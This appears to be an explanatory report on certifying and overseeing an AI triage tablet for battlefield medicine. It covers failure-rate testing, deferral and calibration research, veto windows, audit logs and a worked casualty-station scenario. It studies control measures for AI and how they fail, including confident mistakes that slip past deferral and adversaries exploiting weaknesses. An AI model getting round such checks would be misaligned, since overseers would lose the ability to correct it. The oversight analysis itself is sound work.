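Before the commander signs, she needs evidence that the tablet stays within its limits. Testers can't count right answers in contested cases, but surgeons who disagree about who should get the blood still agree that many answers are unacceptable, such as giving it to a man with a sprained wrist or to one who has already died. Testers can list such answers and count how often the tablet gives one.

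If the tablet fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit of the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, after a clean set of trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the tablet fails once, they need about 4,740 trials in all to make the same claim. If engineers then repair the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested different software. The ground-collision system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure, which would put its failure rate below about 1 in 560, provided the test flights resembled the dives pilots get into.

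The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each by changing a pulse rate or a name. If the tablet's failures depend on the scenario and not on those details, the testers have only 30 useful trials, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that makes 10,000 such decisions a year would make ten unacceptable choices a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without an unacceptable choice. Only a simulator could supply that many, and a simulator omits anything its designers didn't think to include. The formula also assumes that each kind of case arises as often in the field as it did in the test, but an enemy who has found a weakness will make the cases that exploit it more common.

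Researchers have started to build tests for unacceptable answers. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses a set of questions to check whether language models follow military doctrine, and its developers want procurement officers to require commercial models to pass it. They warn against treating a high score as "readiness for autonomous use", because the questions don't cover long plans, decisions that take several steps, or uncertain sensor readings in real time. Leaving out sensor readings is a serious omission for the medic, whose tablet would get its facts from sensors strapped to wounded men in the dark.

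### The certificate that DARPA asked for

DARPA expected an army to want an approval procedure as well as test results, so it asked the programme's policy team, called Technical Area 4 in the call for bids, to write a certification model for triage algorithms. The model would help determine who would benefit from an algorithm and when to adopt it. The team had to propose a way of assessing each element in the model, such as a test and a metric for performance. It also had to recommend changes to Pentagon policy, hold two outreach events in each phase, and lead a review of the legal and moral implications of design choices while the other teams were still making them.

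The team consists of the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) and the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). DARPA wanted the draft model by the end of Phase 2, which began in April 2025 and was planned to last 18 months. The draft was therefore due around October 2026, but none appears to be public.

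The related public work is much less specific, and it would not be enough for a hospital commander to decide whether to sign. Four staff members from the two institutions took part in a DARPA podcast in 2024. DARPA also planned to use a survey of disaster-medicine experts, the *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study*, in the programme's ethics panels. The experts gave only moderate support to strict statistical validation of AI tools before use. ARLIS held a workshop on testing AI in operations, though not necessarily for In the Moment. According to ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), participants thought the greatest problem in developing such systems was a lack of attention to the human element.

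*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers defence AI in general, gives a better idea of what a certificate could look like. It requires explicit arguments backed by evidence, plus a plan for keeping them valid throughout the system's life. For the tablet, one claim might be that it never ranks casualties by unit. The evidence would be that the software doesn't receive the casualty's unit and that it passed 3,000 trials in which uniforms and names varied. The plan would be to repeat the trials after every update.

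Retuning makes certification harder. DARPA hoped that soldiers in the field might some day use its probes to fine-tune an algorithm as the last step before accepting it. A certificate for one commander's settings would then give little assurance about another commander's. The certifying body would have to test the whole range of settings. The method that Adams and colleagues built makes this practical because it can apply any target to the same stored ratings.

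### When should the tablet hand a case back?

The tablet should hand a case back if a person would probably decide better and there is time to ask. For cases with right answers, the rule follows from the comparison of expected losses. Hand the case back when

(s − h) × H > d × t

where s and h are the chances that the software and the human are wrong, H is the harm from a wrong choice, d is the harm from each minute of delay, and t is the number of minutes the human needs. In the earlier triage example, a wrong choice caused 0.3 extra deaths, each minute of delay caused 0.01, and the surgeon was wrong 5 per cent of the time. If she can answer in two minutes, the tablet should ask her whenever its own chance of being wrong is above about 12 per cent. If she needs ten minutes, the threshold rises to 38 per cent.

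In a contested case, s and h have no meaning, so the tablet needs another signal for when to act on its own. It could carry models of several surgeons and act alone only when they all choose the same casualty, although surgeons can share a mistaken belief. If the models disagreed, the tablet would ask the surgeon on duty when there was time and follow the commander's signed priorities when there wasn't. The surgeon's answer would be no more correct than the tablet's, but a person with the authority to decide would have made the choice and could defend it.

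Computer scientists have studied the factual version of the problem as "learning to defer". An engineer trains the software on past cases that record both the right answer and an expert's answer, and it learns to pass on those the expert is more likely to get right. It may therefore keep cases in which its confidence is low and pass on others in which its confidence is higher. If it judges 70 per cent of chest wounds correctly and the medic 60 per cent, it should keep them. If it judges 85 per cent of burns correctly and the surgeon 95 per cent, it should pass them on, provided she can answer soon enough.

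When several experts are available, the software also has to learn which one to refer each case to. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this with three simulated experts, each good at recognising different kinds of object in photographs. The penalty for consulting an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake. The paper compared its method with a simple rule under which the software kept any picture if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise sent it to an expert at random. The paper's method sent pictures to more suitable experts, who were right much more often.

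All this fails if the software's confidence is wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the tablet decides every case itself when it is at least 90 per cent confident. If its confidence is calibrated, it should make at most about ten mistakes in 100 such cases. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, it makes about 30 and hands back none of those cases.

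Calibration tends to break down when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on altered data. On average, 9.9 per cent of the test samples were confident mistakes, which deferral could not catch because it is triggered by low confidence. Training first on satellite images did not prevent these mistakes. The rate was 14 per cent for models trained that way and 6 per cent for models first trained on ordinary photographs.

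In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the software produces a set of possible answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. It passes the case to a suitable expert if its confidence is too low. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those in the calibration data. It also presupposes a right answer, so it could apply to predicting whether a soldier will survive but not to deciding whether he should get the blood.

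The tablet therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on its confidence. It could compare the time since injury, the temperature and the expected evacuation time with the ranges in its test data, and hand the case back if any falls outside them. It should probably do so without recommending anything, because De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on algorithms when the data differed from the training data.

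The human's reliability changes too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most of this research treats it as fixed, although fatigue affects people's performance. Their software uses an expert's recent results to decide whether to defer. If a surgeon is right 95 per cent of the time when fresh and 80 per cent after 20 hours on duty, a tablet that is right 85 per cent of the time should stop deferring to her once her accuracy falls below its own. But on a battlefield, nobody may know for hours whether her recent answers were right, and in contested cases nobody ever will. The number of hours since she last slept would be a cruder signal, but it could be available immediately.

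An army can also decide in advance to leave a whole category of cases to people. Singh describes research on crossing a minefield, in which a drone films the road and either a person or an AI judges whether it is clear. The AI was faster, but its performance varied greatly with the terrain, while the person's was steadier. A commander could therefore leave difficult terrain to people. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a similar policy for hospitals, which automates admission decisions except for the patients for whom doctors' judgment adds most. The paper cautions that this may not be good enough for real triage, since guidelines call for decision rules that catch at least 99 per cent of the patients they are meant to find.

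### How long should a veto window be?

A veto window is long enough if trained people can notice and reverse a wrong choice within it while doing the rest of their job. An army can measure this by inserting wrong choices into an exercise without warning and timing how long medics take to stop them. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a setting that researchers could adapt. Medical experts send simulated pandemic patients home, to a ward or to intensive care, and the patients arrive in an order that creates moral dilemmas.

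Suppose testers plant 100 wrong choices. The medics reverse 30 within ten seconds, 60 within 20 seconds and 70 within 40 seconds, and they never notice the other 30. Extending the time allowed for reversing a choice from ten seconds to 20 would stop twice as many mistakes. Extending it beyond 40 seconds would stop no more, but a clearer display or better training might.

The test should reproduce the busiest hour the medics are likely to face. If ten choices arrive together and each takes 15 seconds to check, a lone medic needs two and a half minutes to check them all. The window must be that long, or the envelope must limit how many choices the tablet can announce at once.

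If people won't have time to review a system's decisions, they must control it by setting limits in advance on what it may do. With the Phalanx ship-defense gun, for example, the captain exercises control mainly by deciding whether to switch on automatic fire in the waters where the ship is operating. The captain should still have a stop button, but nobody should count it as the safeguard that makes the system acceptable.

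ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. This would improve oversight by making full autonomy an exception that somebody has to request. But five seconds is less than the 7 or 10 seconds that Horowitz and Kahn gave people just to recognise an aircraft's shape, and it is too short to check whether a building is still a barracks. A law could instead require the military to measure how long its operators need and to publish its method.

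In the Moment's trials did not measure veto times, because DARPA had ruled out human supervision of the difficult decisions. Yet Matt Turek expected the research to support both fully automated systems and semi-automated ones that people could override. Anyone who builds a semi-automated system will still have to measure veto times.

The commander also has to choose a safe default for when the tablet fails or reaches its operating limits. A drone hunting tanks can break off, but doing nothing isn't safe for a ship under missile attack, or for the medic, since both soldiers might die while he waits. His default could be a printed card that tells him to treat the worst injured first. The disaster-medicine experts also showed only weak support for replacing printed disaster plans with AI-guided interfaces.

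### Afterwards

The log should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct each decision. It should record the data available to the tablet, the options it evaluated and rejected, the software version, the profile it followed, and whether anyone had time to object. War on the Rocks cites the review of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which was able to establish what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software nominates targets, a force can't learn from its mistakes in the same way.

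Advisory systems need the same records, because overworked people can end up letting them decide. British researchers designed ATRACT, a drone that helps medics triage casualties, to support people in an "auditable manner" rather than act as a fully autonomous agent, according to *ATRACT* (2026). *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* says they planned for traceability at the design stage, although they don't intend to deploy this version. *Transforming in Contact* (2026), which deals with government crises more widely, pairs auditable logs with a central register of models. After a bad decision, an army could use such a register to find every other tablet running the same version of a model.

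Reviewers won't have time to examine every decision in a long campaign. If they pick 60 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one example of a fault that affects 5 per cent of decisions. For a fault that affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 6 per cent. They should also review every veto, every complaint and every case in which different surgeons' models disagreed.

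Someone must be able to withdraw the delegation without the agreement of the people who find it useful. The commander should set clear triggers for this beforehand. For example, a single forbidden choice could suspend the tablet until engineers explain the choice. Disagreement with the commander is less reliable evidence of a problem, because a tablet that matches her in 80 per cent of contested cases in the long run will still differ from her in four or more out of ten about 12 per cent of the time. She should therefore judge its priorities on several nights' decisions unless the mismatch is glaring.

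### Forty wounded and two medics

A rocket attack leaves 40 wounded at a casualty station with two medics. The figures in this case are invented. The hospital commander, a surgeon who signed the delegation a month earlier, can answer a question by radio in two minutes.

| Term | What the commander signed |
|---|---|
| Envelope | This station, for 12 hours, with more than five casualties per medic and evacuation within two hours |
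| Decisions | Whom to treat next, and who gets blood |
| Kept by people | Evacuation, and any decision to stop treatment |
| Forbidden | Ranking by unit, nationality or blame; giving blood to anyone it can't help |
| Judgment copied | The commander's own, within limits set by the medical service |
| Take-over | A medic has not chosen within 60 seconds, or has handed the choice to the tablet |
| Hand-back | Models of three surgeons disagree, and the casualties can wait two minutes |
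| Veto window | 20 seconds |
| Default | The printed card |
| Lapse | Three months after signing, or at any change of commander or software |

The two medics take ten minutes to see all 40 casualties, spending half a minute with each to stop the worst bleeding and attach sensors. They then hand the choices to the tablet. Treatment averages six minutes per casualty, so the pair need two hours to treat everyone, and one or the other needs a new patient about every three minutes.

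The models of the three surgeons agree on 30 of the 40 choices. Of the other ten, six involve casualties who can wait, and the tablet passes those to the commander. In the remaining four, the tablet applies her signed priorities. The software therefore makes 34 of the choices and she makes six.

One of the four cases concerns the two soldiers and the last unit of blood. Pressure isn't stopping the bleeding, so two minutes is too long to wait. The commander is the surgeon who would rather not lose both men, and the tablet indicates that the second soldier will get the blood. The medic has 20 seconds to press stop. He can't reconsider the surgeon's priorities in that time, and it isn't his job to, but he can see that a sensor has slipped off the second soldier's arm or that the man has just died. The window is mainly useful for catching facts like these, which are obvious to someone beside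 the casualty but missing from the tablet.

Suppose the tablet made no unacceptable choices in 3,000 trials, and this showed that it makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions. The chance of at least one unacceptable choice in its 34 decisions is then at most 3.3 per cent. If the medics stop 60 per cent of such choices within 20 seconds, as they did in the exercise, the chance that they fail to stop at least one is at most about 1.4 per cent. Neither figure includes contested choices that turn out badly even though the tablet followed its instructions.

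If enemy fire closes the helicopter route and evacuation will now take five hours, the station is outside the envelope. The tablet stops deciding and the medics use the card. In the earlier triage example, using the card led to fewer mistakes than using a tablet outside its tested conditions, so the switch makes sense even though it may feel perverse in an emergency. The commander could authorise the tablet again if it had passed tests with long evacuations, but she shouldn't do so just because the medics are overwhelmed.

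Reviewing all 40 decisions at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours, so reviewers can finish within a few days. When the first soldier's father asks why his son went without blood, the log shows that two competent surgeons would have disagreed and that the tablet applied the priorities the commander had signed. She can then explain why she chose those priorities.

### Does oversight give back the time that delegation saved?

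At the casualty station, hand-backs and veto windows use up only some of the time that delegation saves. If the commander had to approve all 40 choices, the medics would wait a combined 80 minutes for her. With six hand-backs, they wait 12. The 34 veto windows would add another 11 minutes if the medics stood still during each one, but they can use most of that time to walk to the next patient. Most of the oversight happens weeks before the attack or days after it, when it delays nobody's treatment.

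An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could improve oversight without slowing it down, for example by having a second system continually challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help, but the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The second system would also need a source of information other than the targeting database, which was wrong about the school in Minab.

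The objection is stronger for preparation. If an enemy changes its jamming on Monday, a force that needs 3,000 new trials and a signature can't respond on Tuesday. Engineers can rerun old tests on new software overnight, but people need longer to write new scenarios. Until they finish, the force must use the older version, narrow the conditions in which the algorithm may decide, or go back to human decisions, and in some weeks people will die as a result.

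Checking targets for air strikes often requires more officers rather than more time, because officers can check different targets at once. Four minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 67 hours, or nine officers working eight-hour shifts. If a proper check with a recent image takes 20 minutes, the force needs 42 officers. But no number of officers can properly check a truck that appears for 90 seconds and then drives into a tunnel. Unless the commander has already authorised attacks on such trucks in such places, based on tests in which nobody corrected the software, she must let it go.
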